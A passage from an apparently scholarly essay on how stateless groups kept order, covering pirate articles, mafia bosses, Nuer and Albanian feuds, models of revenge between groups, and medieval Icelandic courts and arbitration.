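Eighty men can restrain their captain only if they act together. A sailor who draws a pistol on him alone is likely to die, no matter how many of his shipmates privately agree with him. Leeson argues that written articles solved this problem by settling in advance what counted as abuse. If everyone has sworn that the captain gets two shares and he takes ten, each man can see the breach and knows that the others see it too. The *General History* questions what an oath could be worth among such people, but reports that Roberts thought the articles secure because it was in everyone's interest to observe them, which is close to the definition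 of a self-enforcing arrangement.

Men could also leave. They often joined a different crew for the next expedition, and crews that sailed together could separate when they liked, so a captain with a bad reputation would have had trouble recruiting. But men couldn't leave in mid-ocean, and the rule about sharing £1,000 first looks like an attempt to stop them from leaving too soon.

### Why merchant captains had more power

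Many pirates had left merchant ships on which the captain was close to an autocrat. Leeson attributes the difference between merchant and pirate captains to ownership. Merchant ships usually belonged to merchants on land, who couldn't watch a crew that was away for months and might steal cargo, damage the vessel or work slowly. The owners therefore appointed a captain to control the crew, and the law let him beat sailors and dock their pay. Letting the sailors vote him out would have defeated the purpose. Pirates had stolen their ship, so the crew were also its owners and had no absent investors to protect.

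Privateers, private ships with a government licence to rob the enemy, did much the same work as pirate ships. Businessmen paid for the privateering voyage that Woodes Rogers of Bristol led round the world in 1708, and they sent representatives along. Rogers kept naval discipline, Hanna reports, and put one man in irons for saying he wished he were aboard a pirate ship. Absent owners therefore seem to matter for discipline even when the business is plunder. But merchant ships also had far fewer hands than pirate ships, some 13 to 17 on a vessel of 200 tons. Pirates had five times as many people to do the sailing, so they could be easier on a man who worked slowly.

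### Why mafias have bosses

Sicilian mafia families have no absent investors either, yet their bosses can order a member's death. Leeson and Rogers think this is because newcomers can easily enter the business. Easy entry creates competition that lowers everyone's income, so those already in the trade gain by agreeing to divide it up and keep others out. Criminals can enforce such an agreement by killing anyone who breaks it. But if every member may kill, one mistaken punishment can start a war among all of them, so they leave the violence to a boss. The boss may then turn on them, a risk worth accepting only if competition would otherwise be severe.

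In Sicily a man could set up as a protector or an extortionist with a gun, and sometimes with just his fists. A pirate needed an armed ship, people who could sail it, some knowledge of where merchants travelled and a buyer for the stolen goods. Since a ship needed at least five men, a thousand pirates could form at most 200 crews, while a thousand protectors could all compete separately. About 2,400 pirates were active at the peak, enough for some 30 crews of average size. Pirate crews had so few rivals and so much ocean that they had little to gain from a boss who would keep others out.

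Bosses arose where members were easier to supervise, so difficulty of supervision does not explain them. Most mafia families have only 10 to 30 members, and it is easier to check whether a mafioso has collected a fee than whether a pirate fought as hard as he could. Leeson and Rogers find further support in the heroin trade, which the mafia entered on a large scale in the 1970s. The trade required laboratories, chemists and foreign contacts, and members dealt with whomever they liked, usually without asking a boss. This evidence is more mixed, because police pressure also weakened the mafia's central bodies, as Leeson and Rogers acknowledge. The families had also set up a national commission in 1975, after the heroin trade had taken off. Leeson and Rogers reply that the commission regulated protection and not drugs.

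They also argue that pirates could have formed a cartel if they had wanted one, since for a time nearly all of them shared a base on New Providence in the Bahamas. The shared base shows that pirates could have made an agreement, but not that they could have policed it. A boss in Palermo can find out who is collecting money in his streets, but a pirate captain would have struggled to learn what another crew had taken off the coast of Africa. The size of the sea may therefore explain why there were no pirate bosses equally as well as the cost of a ship does.

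Leaving a mafia family was also much harder than leaving a pirate crew, so a boss had less reason to treat his men well. Antonio Calderone, a member of the Sicilian mafia who later described it, learned at his initiation that anyone who left would be killed.

### How much of this can be believed?

Articles survive for only a handful of crews, and much of the colourful detail comes from the *General History*, whose author certainly made some things up. One of its captains, Misson, is fictional, and Hanna regards its most famous political speech, attributed to the pirate Samuel Bellamy, as a total fabrication for well-off readers. Even Roberts's articles are second-hand, because his men had thrown the signed original overboard. The book's author suspected that the missing parts were too horrid to reveal.

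The broad outline of how pirate crews governed themselves is better supported than the details. William Snelgrave, a slave-ship captain whom pirates captured off Sierra Leone in 1719, also described a quartermaster who could overrule the captain, and trial records and newspapers contain further evidence of elections and votes. *From the Caribbean to Craignish* (Wilson 2018) uses nineteen confessions by men arrested in Scotland in 1720 to trace the voyage of the crew that Howell Davis led before Roberts, from a mutiny in 1718 to the departure of some of the crew under Kennedy. The confessions confirm that the company split, whether or not the *General History*'s story of treachery is true.

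*'Piratical Schemes and Contracts'* (Fox 2013), a study of pirate articles, concludes that crews were less equal and less democratic than most historians have claimed, and that they took nearly all their customs from lawful society. Borrowed rules can still be self-enforcing, so this does little to weaken the claim that crews could keep them without a court. But it casts doubt on the claim that pirates devised the rules because they suited piracy, since crews may have carried on with what they already knew.

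The most damaging objection is that some pirates did not freely consent to the articles. As volunteers became scarce, pirates forced captured sailors to join, and Hanna argues that the articles then became a means of holding them. A colonial court would probably convict anyone who had signed, so a man who had signed under threat could no longer safely escape. Jonathan Barlow, whom pirates captured in 1724, said that his captors threatened to cut off his finger for a ring and to shoot him down the throat. Leeson replies that many sailors only pretended that pirates had forced them, sometimes with the pirates' help, because this was their best defence if caught. But some evidence of coercion is hard to dismiss. Witnesses said that Joseph Sweester, whose friends had advertised in a Boston newspaper that he was a captive, refused orders and spent most of his time sobbing in the hold.

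If many men signed the articles under threat, they did not really consent, but the captain may have been just as restrained. A willing and well-armed majority could keep him to two shares of the plunder while terrorising everyone else on board. Under the folk theorem, an arrangement can hold without being fair to everyone in it. Leeson's account of free agreement best fits the early crews, which could find volunteers more easily.

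People outside the crew had no protection. According to Wilson, Davis's men took part in 21 reported attacks off West Africa. They plundered and released 15 ships, burned three, kept three, and burned trading posts on the Gambia and in Sierra Leone. Some pirates treated captured Africans as worthless cargo and threw them overboard. Pirate rules made men fight bravely and stopped them quarrelling over the loot, which made them more dangerous to everyone they met.

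### How governments ended it

Pirates could rule themselves at sea, but they needed somewhere on land to sell stolen goods and spend the money. In the seventeenth century, people in many colonial ports bought the goods and let pirates settle down afterwards. After the peace of 1713, those communities turned against them. The British Crown offered a pardon in 1717 to pirates who surrendered before September 1718, and courts hanged many of those who carried on. Merchants pressed for action when piracy hurt their trade, as Wilson (2017) shows for Caribbean sugar, Virginian tobacco and African slaves.

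The navy caught few pirates directly, because its information was often out of date and its larger ships could not follow small ones into shallow water. But convoys and guardships made the richest routes risky for pirates and drove them towards coasts with poorer defences. The navy did sometimes win outright, as in 1722, when a warship's crew killed Roberts off West Africa and a court there hanged 52 of his men.

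Historians disagree about how thoroughly this cut pirates off. Wilson stresses that they could still trade and slip ashore wherever no officials were watching. Kennedy's party tried to slip ashore in 1720, when a storm drove them into a Scottish sea loch. They ran their ship aground and scattered, but the authorities caught 21 of them. Hanna puts more weight on the closing of the ports, after which joining a pirate crew meant giving up home and family for good. Few sailors would do that, so captains resorted to forcing men to join. By the 1730s the only pirates in the colonial newspapers were Spanish. Both historians attribute the crews' disappearance to outside pressure, and neither blames captains who had seized power.

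## Does the threat of revenge keep the peace between groups?

The ranchers, traders and pirates described so far mostly punished people in their own group. A man who kills someone from another village is harder to punish, because he can go home to relatives who may think he was in the right and don't want to give him up. The victim's relatives may be unable to reach him, or to learn which of several men struck the blow. In many societies without a sovereign, they could take revenge on his relatives instead. This can start a feud, a chain of retaliation in which groups answer a killing with another killing or settle it with a payment. Some anthropologists have argued that fear of feuds prevents much of the violence that would otherwise occur in societies without a ruler.

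### How revenge could deter

Collective liability makes a whole group answerable for what any member does. This is harsh, since a man can be killed for his cousin's crime, but it gives everyone in the family a reason to restrain the cousin. They know his temper and, unlike the victim's family in the next village, they can hide his spear, pay his debts or warn him that they won't stand by him.

Taking revenge is dangerous, so the threat of it deters only if people expect the victim's side to go through with it. Feuding peoples commonly treat revenge as a duty and despise those who neglect it, which makes the threat credible. This duty also makes a feud hard to stop, since each act of revenge is a fresh injury for the other side to avenge.

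Compensation, a payment that ends the right to revenge, can stop a feud. The killer's relatives share the cost, so they still have a reason to restrain him, and the victim's relatives don't have to risk another death. But a family must be willing to accept payment, or its enemies have no reason to offer any, and if it accepts too readily, it looks like an easy target.

### A killing among the Nuer

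The best-known account of such a settlement concerns the Nuer, cattle herders in what is now South Sudan. *The Nuer* (Evans-Pritchard 1940) describes a people with no ruler and no courts, although a colonial government had recently begun to intervene. In a year among them, Evans-Pritchard never heard anyone bring a case before any judge. A Nuer who felt wronged challenged the other man to fight, and quarrels began over things as small as a borrowed dance ornament. Men of the same village fought with clubs, because a death from a spear might split the village, but men of different villages used spears, and every adult man on both sides joined in.

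A Nuer man who had killed someone hurried to the home of a leopard-skin chief, who had ritual powers connected with the earth. The chief cut the killer's arm with a fishing spear to let out the dead man's blood, which Nuer believed had entered him, and sacrificed an animal. Until the chief had done this, the killer could neither eat nor drink. He then stayed as a guest, since nobody could shed blood in a chief's homestead. The dead man's paternal kin had a duty to avenge him, so they watched from time to time for a chance to spear the killer outside. They also had the right to kill the killer's close paternal relatives, but not his cousins through his mother or his father's sister, who belonged to other lineages.

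The chief waited some weeks, until the dead man's family had held the mortuary ceremony and tempers had cooled. He found out how many cattle the killer's relatives owned and whether they would pay, and then took the offer to the dead man's family. They refused, because honour required it, however much they wanted the cattle. More distant relatives, who would receive none of the cattle and had less pride at stake, urged them to accept.

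If the family held out, the chief could threaten a curse. He rubbed ashes on the back of an ox, declared that many of them would die if they insisted on revenge, and raised his spear to kill the animal. One of the family then seized his arm and told him they would take the cattle, but only to honour him. The threat let the family back down without looking weak. Evans-Pritchard compares all this to a game in which everyone knows when to stand firm and when to yield.

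Compensation for a killing was in theory 40 to 50 cattle, which might take years to pay. After about 20 had been paid, the two sides held ceremonies of atonement, and the killer's relatives could move about with less fear. The chief delivered the cattle because the killer's relatives would not have dared to. The dead man's kin divided some of the animals among themselves and used others to marry a wife in his name, so that he would have heirs. The chief gained little. He received two animals but gave one to a kinsman who helped him, and he had fed the killer for weeks and often contributed a cow to the payment.

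A leopard-skin chief had no power to force anyone to settle. He usually came from outside the clan that dominated the area, which made him easier for both sides to accept, but he could succeed only if both wanted a settlement. Even when they settled, the dead man's family promised his ghost that they would one day avenge him properly, and prayed that the new wife would bear a son to do it. Nuer told Evans-Pritchard that "a feud never ends". Most of what he knew about these negotiations also came from what Nuer told him, since he attended such talks only once, in unusual circumstances.

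### When the two sides live far apart

How a killing ended depended heavily on how closely the two sides lived and dealt with each other.

| Killer and victim | What usually followed |
|---|---|
| Close paternal kin, such as cousins | A quick settlement, for perhaps 20 cattle |
| Same village or nearby villages | A quick settlement, often with one cow paid at once |
| Different small sections of a tribe | Efforts to settle, but unsettled feuds accumulated |
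| Different large sections of a tribe | Payment in theory, seldom in practice; kin waited for the next general fight |
| Different tribes | No claim to payment at all |

Nuer neighbours settled feuds because they could not live together otherwise. People at feud could not eat from the same dishes or even in the same homesteads, and everyone in a village ate in everyone else's homestead. If a man speared someone from a nearby village, his people might send the victim's family a sheep to sacrifice and the spear to treat with magic. The family would then usually accept cattle as compensation without much reluctance, even if the wounded man died.

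Distance removed this reason to settle and also weakened the threat of revenge. Evans-Pritchard argues that people paid compensation mainly because they feared the club and the spear, and avengers could not easily strike at a man several days' walk away. A member of a weak lineage had similar difficulty threatening even people nearby, since nobody was much afraid of his kin. Collective liability therefore protected people with strong relatives much better than those without.

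Fights between distant sections also grew larger. When one section fought another, its members put aside their feuds with each other and joined in. Many men might die on each side in a big battle, and nobody would pay compensation for their deaths.

Evans-Pritchard calls fear of starting a feud the main guarantee of a Nuer's life and property. He also reports that Nuer killed each other frequently and that he rarely saw a senior man without scars from a club or a spear. His account contains no comparison that could show whether they would have fought more without the fear of feuds. By the time he arrived, fear of the government was also preventing some of the larger fights.

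### Relatives on both sides

The anthropologist Max Gluckman thought that people kept the peace partly because they feared revenge and partly because their loyalties conflicted. In *The Peace in the Feud* (1955), he reworked Evans-Pritchard's material to argue that the customs that divide people also bring them back together. A Nuer man could not marry his close kin, so his wife came from another group. If his brothers killed one of hers, he could no longer eat with his in-laws, and his children might lose the help of their mother's family. He therefore had good reason to want his brothers to pay compensation. Similarly, a man who lived among his mother's people might find his neighbours feuding with his father's kin.

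Each side had some such people, who would lose more than others if the quarrel continued, whether or not they were peaceful by temperament. Gluckman wrote that a man's several loyalties "strike at the strength of his loyalty to any one ...". He found the same pattern elsewhere. A Times Higher Education review of his book on custom and conflict gives the example of enemies who have to hold a rain ceremony together in a drought.

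Gluckman also used Elizabeth Colson's research among the Plateau Tonga, in what is now Zambia. The Tonga had no state before colonial rule. They traced descent through the mother and married outside their clan, so a father always belonged to a different clan from his children. If a member of his clan killed a member of theirs, his children were among the people with a claim to revenge. Clan members were also scattered over many villages, so neither clan could gather in one place and treat everyone elsewhere as an enemy. In a killing that Colson recorded in the 1940s, relations between the two clans became so awkward that people with ties to both pressed for compensation. The British governed the area by then and would have punished open revenge, so the case is better evidence of why people wanted a settlement than of their ability to keep the peace alone.

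In *Kinship and Credit among the Nuer*, Okamura and Glickman disagree about what Gluckman meant. Glickman reads him as saying that feuds stayed short because paternal kin lived apart. Okamura replies that Gluckman had in mind all the ties of kinship, marriage and community together, and thought their effect in limiting the spread of disputes was mostly local. On Okamura's reading, the theory predicts peace among neighbours but gives little reason to expect it between strangers, which is what Evans-Pritchard reported.

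The ties also sometimes crossed tribal lines. *Tribal Boundaries and Border Wars* (Johnson 1982) examines relations between the Nuer and the neighbouring Dinka, whom most writers describe as constant enemies. Nuer conquered Dinka land in the nineteenth century but later absorbed many individual Dinka. The resulting kinship brought some Nuer closer to particular Dinka groups than to distant Nuer.

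It is hard to know how much of the peace these ties caused. Evans-Pritchard heard that feuds were unlikely between groups that had often intermarried, but families may also avoid marrying into a group they expect to fight. And a wife may badly want her husband and her brothers to make peace but have no say in whether they do.

### Rules that limit revenge

Feuding peoples in the Balkans had detailed rules about whom an avenger could kill, where and when. In *Blood Revenge* (1984), the anthropologist Christopher Boehm reconstructed feuds among the tribes of Montenegro before a central government suppressed them in the nineteenth century. Avengers were supposed to leave women alone, and families could agree a truce. When both sides wanted to end a feud, a court of respected men counted the dead and wounded on each side and required payment only for the difference. A clan could also disown a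 member whose behaviour was likely to draw it into a feud. Boehm concludes that Montenegrins knew how much harm feuds did and managed them deliberately, as a way to punish offences without a general war.

Northern Albanians had a similar body of customary law, the Kanun of Lekë Dukagjini, which a Franciscan priest, Shtjefën Gjeçov, collected in the early twentieth century. In its older form, only the killer was liable. Later practice extended liability to every male in his household, including a baby in the cradle, and to close cousins and nephews for the first 24 hours. Women were exempt, and no avenger could kill a man inside his home. A *besa*, or pledged truce, gave the killer's family a period of safety, and anyone who broke it disgraced himself. The killer was expected to attend his victim's funeral under the truce's protection.

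Rules like these help both sides agree on which killings are revenge and which are new attacks. If an avenger kills one man of the right household, in the open and outside a truce, the other family can recognize the killing as revenge and may accept that they are even. Killing a guest or a woman counts as a new attack. Without such rules, each side would count its own killings as revenge and the other's as new attacks, and no settlement could satisfy both.

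### Punish your own, or blame them all

In 1996 the political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin modelled peace between groups in *Explaining Interethnic Cooperation*. In their model, people meet members of their own group and of other groups at random, and each meeting is a prisoner's dilemma. People know how members of their own group have behaved, but they cannot tell outsiders apart, so they cannot single out one who cheated earlier.

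Fearon and Laitin found that two different equilibria can keep the peace. In a spiral equilibrium, an offence by one outsider leads the victim's group to treat all outsiders as enemies, and the outsiders respond in kind. If everyone expects this, everyone has a reason to behave. In the other equilibrium, in-group policing, the victim's group ignores the offence and keeps cooperating because it expects the offender's own group to find and punish him.

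Revenge against a whole group and policing that punishes only the offender can look equally peaceful until someone makes a mistake. Suppose that each member of two groups of 100 people meets someone from the other group every round, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving offence by accident. At least one accident then happens in about 18 per cent of rounds. If each one sets off ten rounds of general hostility, the groups are at odds about 65 per cent of the time. Under policing, only the offender is punished for ten rounds, so on average about two people in 200 are under punishment at any moment and everyone else carries on as normal.

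The two equilibria also deter in different circumstances, as a cruder calculation than Fearon and Laitin's shows. Use the payoffs from the prisoner's dilemma table, let everyone have one meeting per round, and let p be the share of meetings that are with the other group. Suppose too that punishment, once it starts, is permanent. In a spiral, an offender gains a point today and loses one in every later meeting with outsiders. Keeping the peace pays when

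pδ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, or **δ ≥ 1/(1 + p)**.

Under policing, he loses a point in every later meeting with his own people but can go on cheating outsiders, who take no notice. Keeping the peace then pays when

(1 − p)δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 + pδ/(1 − δ), or **δ ≥ 1/(2(1 − p))**.

If 10 per cent of meetings are with outsiders, δ must be at least 0.91 in a spiral but only 0.56 under policing. If 40 per cent are, δ must be at least 0.71 in a spiral and 0.83 under policing. Policing therefore suits groups that keep mostly to themselves, because an offender depends on his own people for nearly everything. The threat of a spiral deters better where the groups mix a lot, but it also destroys more there when it goes wrong.

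When a group polices its own members, the victims in the other group don't see the punishment. They have to trust people who may be tempted to let a popular cousin off. The threat of a spiraling feud gives the group a reason to act, and compensation gives the victims something they can see and count. But Nuer kinsmen did not punish a killer. They stood by him in fights and helped pay the compensation he owed, so he bore only part of the consequences. Expecting to help pay gave them a reason to restrain him beforehand, but if they failed, their duty to stand by him meant the dispute could grow into a battle.

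### Do lineages that mobilise for revenge have less conflict?

A duty to fight for distant relatives might deter attacks or make quarrels bigger. *Segmentary Lineage Organization and Conflict in Sub-Saharan Africa* (Moscona, Nunn and Robinson, 2020) tests which effect is larger. In a segmentary lineage society, such as the Nuer, people trace descent through only one parent's line. Branches of the family tree act as political units, and close kin live near each other. Few people need to take sides when two brothers quarrel, but men whose nearest common ancestor lived many generations ago can each call on hundreds or even thousands of relatives.

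Moscona and colleagues used older ethnographies to classify 145 African ethnic groups, 74 with segmentary lineages and 71 without, and counted the deadly conflicts in each group's traditional territory from 1997 to 2014. They report 104 to 116 per cent more deadly incidents in the segmentary societies, after allowing for differences between countries and, in some versions, for geography and history. Their coefficients are about 1.1 on a logarithmic scale, though, which would ordinarily mean closer to three times as many. The difference also appeared in local conflicts within a group, where the feud is supposed to keep order.

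Societies with segmentary lineages might be more violent for some other reason, such as poor land or a remote location. Moscona and colleagues therefore compared 68 pairs of neighbouring groups in which only one had segmentary lineages. They divided the land within 60 kilometres of the shared borders into 10,739 squares, ten kilometres on a side. Conflict rose by 0.08 to 0.10 standard deviations at the border into segmentary territory, whereas altitude, farmland and colonial railways showed no such jump. This effect is much smaller than the 0.33 to 0.62 standard deviations found when comparing whole groups, partly because the two populations mix near a border. When they allowed for this mixing, the estimate grew about three and a half times.

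The kinds of conflict also fit the idea that kin obligations turn small quarrels into large ones. Segmentary societies are estimated to have had about twice as many incidents without deaths as other societies, but about nine times as many with more than a hundred deaths. For incidents between parties who had fought in the previous month, the estimate is nearly five times as many, compared with less than three times as many for other incidents. About 18 per cent of conflicts ended in an average year, and segmentary organisation lowered the chance that a conflict would end by about eight percentage points.

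Moscona and colleagues found that slightly more conflicts began in these societies than in others, though the difference was often not statistically significant. If fear of a large feud stopped people from starting trouble, there should have been fewer. So there is no sign that the bigger threat deterred anyone, and there is plenty of evidence that it made fighting worse once it had started.

This is strong evidence against the idea that peace comes from the duty to take revenge, but it does not refute Gluckman. Groups without segmentary lineages may also retaliate, so the comparison is between large and small circles of obligation rather than between groups that feud and groups that don't. The conflicts are also modern political ones, many between rebels and governments, so the data would not include a village quarrel that the elders settled with a few cows.

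Gluckman's version also depends on people with relatives on both sides of a quarrel, and fewer such people live nearby where close kin live together. Moscona and colleagues mention the stateless Tonga as an example of the other kind of society, based on villages that people could join or leave. Their results are what one would expect if quarrels stay small when people have divided loyalties and grow when they don't.

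### Albania after 1991

Albania's communist government suppressed feuds for more than four decades with prison and execution. When it fell in 1991, some northern families took up claims their grandfathers had left unsettled. Others began new feuds, often over land, because families disagreed about who owned the fields the government had collectivised. In 1997 fraudulent investment schemes collapsed, the state briefly lost control of much of the country, and crowds took hundreds of thousands of guns from army stores.

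People revived the duty of revenge more successfully than the limits on it. Many of the elders who had arranged truces were dead or had lost their authority, and younger men knew the Kanun mostly by hearsay. Some killed women and children, whom custom should have protected. The rule that a man was safe at home survived, so men and boys stayed indoors for years and the boys missed school. Even when a court sent the killer to prison, the victim's family might still think that his relatives owed them a life.

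Albanians in neighbouring Kosovo knew the same customs, but from 1990 the folklorist Anton Çetta led a campaign in which families publicly forgave about a thousand feuds. The Serbian government was repressing Kosovo's Albanians at the time, and campaigners told them that this made killing each other too dangerous. Nuer sections likewise dropped their feuds when they had a common enemy to fight.

Nobody knows how many Albanians died in the revived feuds. Campaigners spoke of thousands, but a killing over a debt or a drunken insult is easy to describe as a feud afterwards. Philip Alston, who investigated for the United Nations in 2010, thought such figures were exaggerated. The government's count, which may be too low, fell from 45 feud killings in 1998, the year after the looting, to one in 2009. By then the state had largely recovered control.

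## How did law work where no one was appointed to enforce it?

A Nuer leopard-skin chief could help two families settle a killing but could not rule that one of them was in the wrong, whereas medieval Icelandic courts could. From about 930 until they accepted the Norwegian king's rule in 1262–64, Icelanders had detailed laws, regular assemblies and judges, but no king, army or police. The winner of a case had to enforce the judgment himself or find people to help him. Somali herders have long used a customary law, *xeer*, whose judges also have no police.

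### Chieftains and courts in Iceland

Icelandic chieftains did much of the work of state officials, but as private individuals. Kerekes and Williamson, in *Discovering Law*, count 36 chieftaincies around 930 and 39 from about 965, though several men could share one. A chieftaincy consisted mainly of the rights to vote in the council that made the laws and to appoint judges. Its owner could sell it, give it away or leave it to his heirs.

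A chieftaincy was worth little without followers. Every farmer had to attach himself to a chieftain, but he could choose any chieftain in his own quarter of the country and could switch later. A chieftain who failed to help his followers in their quarrels might lose them, and some who lost followers had to give up or sell their position.

Each group of three chieftains held a local assembly in spring. In June all the chieftains met for two weeks at the Althing, the general assembly, with at least a ninth of their followers. Every local assembly had a court, and the Althing had a Quarter Court for each region. Early in the eleventh century Icelanders added a Fifth Court, which heard appeals and tried offences that threatened the legal system itself, such as bribing judges, lying under oath and helping outlaws. The 36 judges of a court were farmers, not professionals, and the chieftains chose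 them for the occasion. The country's only public official, the Lawspeaker, recited the laws and answered questions about them, but he could not make anyone obey.

### From an injury to outlawry

*Adjudication of Disputes in the Icelandic Commonwealth* (Gogłoza, 2020) reconstructs the procedure from *Grágás*, a body of laws that survives in private thirteenth-century manuscripts. A farmer wounded in an attack had to report it to the five nearest uninvolved householders before the third sunrise. If he died, his killer had to report himself instead, within twelve hours, at the first house where he would be safe from the dead man's relatives. The killer also had to protect the body from animals and say where it was. If he kept quiet, he became a murderer in law and could no longer plead self-defence.

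At least a month before the Althing, the wounded man went to his attacker's home, or as near as he dared, and summoned him in front of two witnesses. He had to state the offence, the penalty and the court. At the Althing he repeated the charge at the Law Rock, before the Lawspeaker and most of the chieftains. Either side could object to a judge closely related to the other side, and the chieftain who had appointed that judge then had to replace him.

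The courts probably sat after midnight, when it was still light in the northern summer. Plaintiffs drew lots for the order of the cases. Each plaintiff swore an oath, proved that he had issued the summons, and called witnesses or a panel of neighbours. Each side could bring at most ten supporters, but the sagas describe larger crowds so often that Gogłoza thinks people routinely broke this rule.

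The judges decided only whether the accused was guilty, since the law fixed the penalty. Minor offences carried fines of three, six or twelve marks, and more serious ones carried outlawry. Lesser outlawry meant three years abroad, while full outlawry lasted for life and allowed anyone to kill the outlaw without penalty. After the sentence, a chieftain held a court to confiscate the outlaw's property.

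With no officials to move a case along, the law imposed duties on private people and penalised those who neglected them.

| Person | Duty | Penalty for neglecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Witness | Attend the assembly and testify | Three years' outlawry |
| Someone who has taken over another's claim | Pursue it in court | Three years' outlawry |
| Judge | Stand down after a valid objection | Three years' outlawry |
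| Chieftain | Appoint enough judges, without delay | A fine and loss of the chieftaincy |
| Defendant | Say which chieftain he follows | Three marks, and loss of the right to have another court hear the case |

These penalties resemble Fudenberg and Maskin's answer to the question of who punishes a reluctant punisher. But someone also had to sue for each of these penalties and be strong enough to collect it.

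### Selling a claim

The economist David Friedman argued in *Private Creation and Enforcement of Law* (1979) that Icelanders protected the weak against the strong by letting a victim transfer his claim to someone powerful enough to pursue it. The two men shook hands before at least two witnesses and agreed, among other things, whether the new owner could settle out of court. The new owner then took the victim's place in the case. In return, he might keep the compensation, or the victim might promise to support him in later disputes.

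Suppose an offence carries a fine of 12 marks and pursuing it costs 2. A poor farmer with a one-in-ten chance of making a powerful neighbour pay can expect to collect 1.2 marks, which is less than the cost, so he drops the case. A chieftain with an eight-in-ten chance can expect 9.6, so the claim is worth 7.6 marks to him after costs. He can buy the claim from the farmer for anything less than that and still gain. The neighbour, who could otherwise have attacked the farmer without paying a fine, now expects to lose 9.6 marks.

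Gogłoza agrees that because claims could be transferred, virtually no Icelander was completely defenceless. But, citing the legal historian William Ian Miller, he adds that the stronger party almost always dictated the terms, and that the sagas sometimes show people using violence to make a victim hand over his claim. In the example, the farmer might get none of the 7.6 marks. The fine would deter his neighbour just as well whoever kept the money, so this objection weakens the idea that the weak were compensated more than the idea that they were protected. Over time, though, a chieftain who collected other people's claims also gained men who owed him favours, so the next victim had to bargain with someone even more powerful.

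Deterrence suffers if nobody strong is willing to take a victim's claim, so it matters how much choice of protector people had. Gogłoza (2018), in *Anarchist Visions of the Medieval Icelandic Non-State Socio-Political Order*, criticises libertarian writers for describing Iceland as a free market in protection. At the start of the twelfth century, only about 4,560 farmers had full political rights, in a population of perhaps 60,000. Most other people were members of a farmer's household and had to follow his chieftain. Most women had to hand their claims to a man. Unmarried women over 20 and widows kept control of claims for assault and minor wounds, but a man still had to represent them in court. Slaves had no political rights. Anyone could castrate or kill an able-bodied vagrant without legal consequences.

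Many farmers with full rights were also less free in practice, because a tenant could not easily leave a chieftain who owned his farm. Historians disagree about how many farmers were tenants and how free they were. According to Gogłoza, the archaeologist Orri Vésteinsson thinks there were about 2,500 leased farms in the twelfth century, and that their tenants were not "politically free in anything but the most technical sense". The historian Jón Viðar Sigurðsson thinks tenants made up no more than a quarter of farmers even in the thirteenth century, and considers them fairly independent.

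Friedman's argument does not require everyone to be able to change chieftains. A tenant wounded by a stranger could sell the claim to his own landlord, who would welcome the money and prestige. This was harder when the landlord was the attacker, because the tenant had to find another powerful man who thought the case worth a quarrel with the landlord, and might lose his farm for trying.

### Judgments that nobody could carry out

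A victim could gain a chieftain's support by transferring the claim to him, but the offender often had a chieftain too. Sigurðsson's *The Role of Arbitration in the Settlement of Disputes in Iceland* traces one such dispute, between the chieftains Einarr Thorgilsson and Hvamm-Sturla, over about fourteen years.

It began around 1157, when Einarr's sister had a child by one of Sturla's in-laws, Thorvard. Thorvard denied being the father and offered to prove his denial by carrying hot iron. He passed the test, and the bishop in charge fined Einarr for the accusation. Einarr later found out that the accusation was true and that Sturla had known. He raised the matter at the Althing, and when mediation failed it went to court. Einarr had never paid his fine, so Sturla brought a case against him as well. The courts sentenced both men to three years' exile.

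Each then seized the other's property. The following year Einarr looted Sturla's farm and set fire to it on his way to the Althing. The bishop arbitrated, but Sturla disliked the result and the quarrel went on. In 1171 the two sides fought a battle, which Einarr lost. Friends of both men persuaded them to let the two most powerful chieftains in the country, Jón Loptsson and Gizurr Hallsson, decide the matter. Einarr and Sturla accepted the decision and made peace in 1172.

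The dispute lasted unusually long, since most ended within weeks or months, but it was settled by arbitration, as was usual. Sigurðsson finds that arbitrators settled almost all major disputes and that chieftains used the courts mainly to put pressure on opponents. Durrenberger (1988) cites Miller's similar, earlier view that very few cases at the Althing ended in a legal resolution and that more ended in violence or arbitration.

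The parties to an arbitration agreed in advance, with a handshake, to accept the result, and each side usually named half the arbitrators. The arbitrators set the injuries on one side against those on the other and awarded compensation for the difference. They could not impose outlawry unless both sides had agreed to it beforehand, so neither side risked ruin by taking part. Chieftains arbitrated in about three-quarters of the cases Sigurðsson studied. The chieftains had reason to be moderate, because they might face the same arguments in a dispute of their own. A party who rejected their decision insulted men it was dangerous to offend.

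A powerful arbitrator could also protect a loser from the winner. Around 1180, the wife of the chieftain Páll Sölvason cut Sturla's face while trying to gouge out his eye. Páll let Sturla set the compensation himself. Icelanders saw this as a gesture of respect and expected a small demand in return, but Sturla asked for the value of 240 cows. Páll turned to Jón Loptsson, who made Sturla reduce his demand but offered to foster Sturla's young son, the future historian Snorri Sturluson. After Jón also honoured Sturla with gifts and an invitation, the compensation fell to the value of 30 cows.

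In *Viking Age Iceland*, Byock explains how people could make such concessions without shame. During a dispute around 1120 between the chieftains Haflidi and Thorgils, a man named Ketil told Haflidi how he had given up his own demand for complete justice. Haflidi soon agreed to reasonable terms. Byock concludes that Icelanders had made it honourable to put order before justice. He also thinks that quarrels cooled when advocates and arbitrators took them over from the angry parties.

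Byock and Miller describe mediators, who brought the two sides together, as men of goodwill. Sigurðsson thinks many had no choice but to mediate, because they had friends or relatives on both sides and could not help one without betraying the other. Gluckman's theory of feuding depends on such people, and they appear in Iceland too, even though it had courts.

In medieval Iceland, lawsuits were part of feuding. Under *Grágás*, a wounded man could lawfully take revenge until the next Althing, and Miller's *Bloodtaking and Peacemaking* treats vengeance, law and peacemaking as inseparable. A chieftain who had obtained a sentence of outlawry could offer to drop it in return for a good settlement, so the sentence was useful to him even if he could never have carried it out.

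The sagas are mostly about powerful people, so the evidence is skewed heavily towards them. *Violence in Medieval Iceland* argues that only chieftains and wealthy farmers had the means to sustain a long feud, and that quarrels involving poorer people were less violent. The courts may therefore have worked better against an ordinary farmer with few allies than the story of Einarr and Sturla suggests. They worked worst between rival chieftains, whose thirteenth-century wars ended in Norwegian rule.

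### Somali xeer

Among Somalis, serious disputes are usually between groups of relatives rather than individuals. The anthropologist I. M. Lewis, who lived among herders in the north in the 1950s, described this system in *A Pastoral Democracy* (1961). Every man belonged to a group of a few hundred to a few thousand men who traced their descent through the male line. The members had agreed to pay and receive compensation together. Such an agreement is called a *xeer*, which is also the word for customary law in general. The compensation is called *mag* in Somali and *diya* in Arabic.

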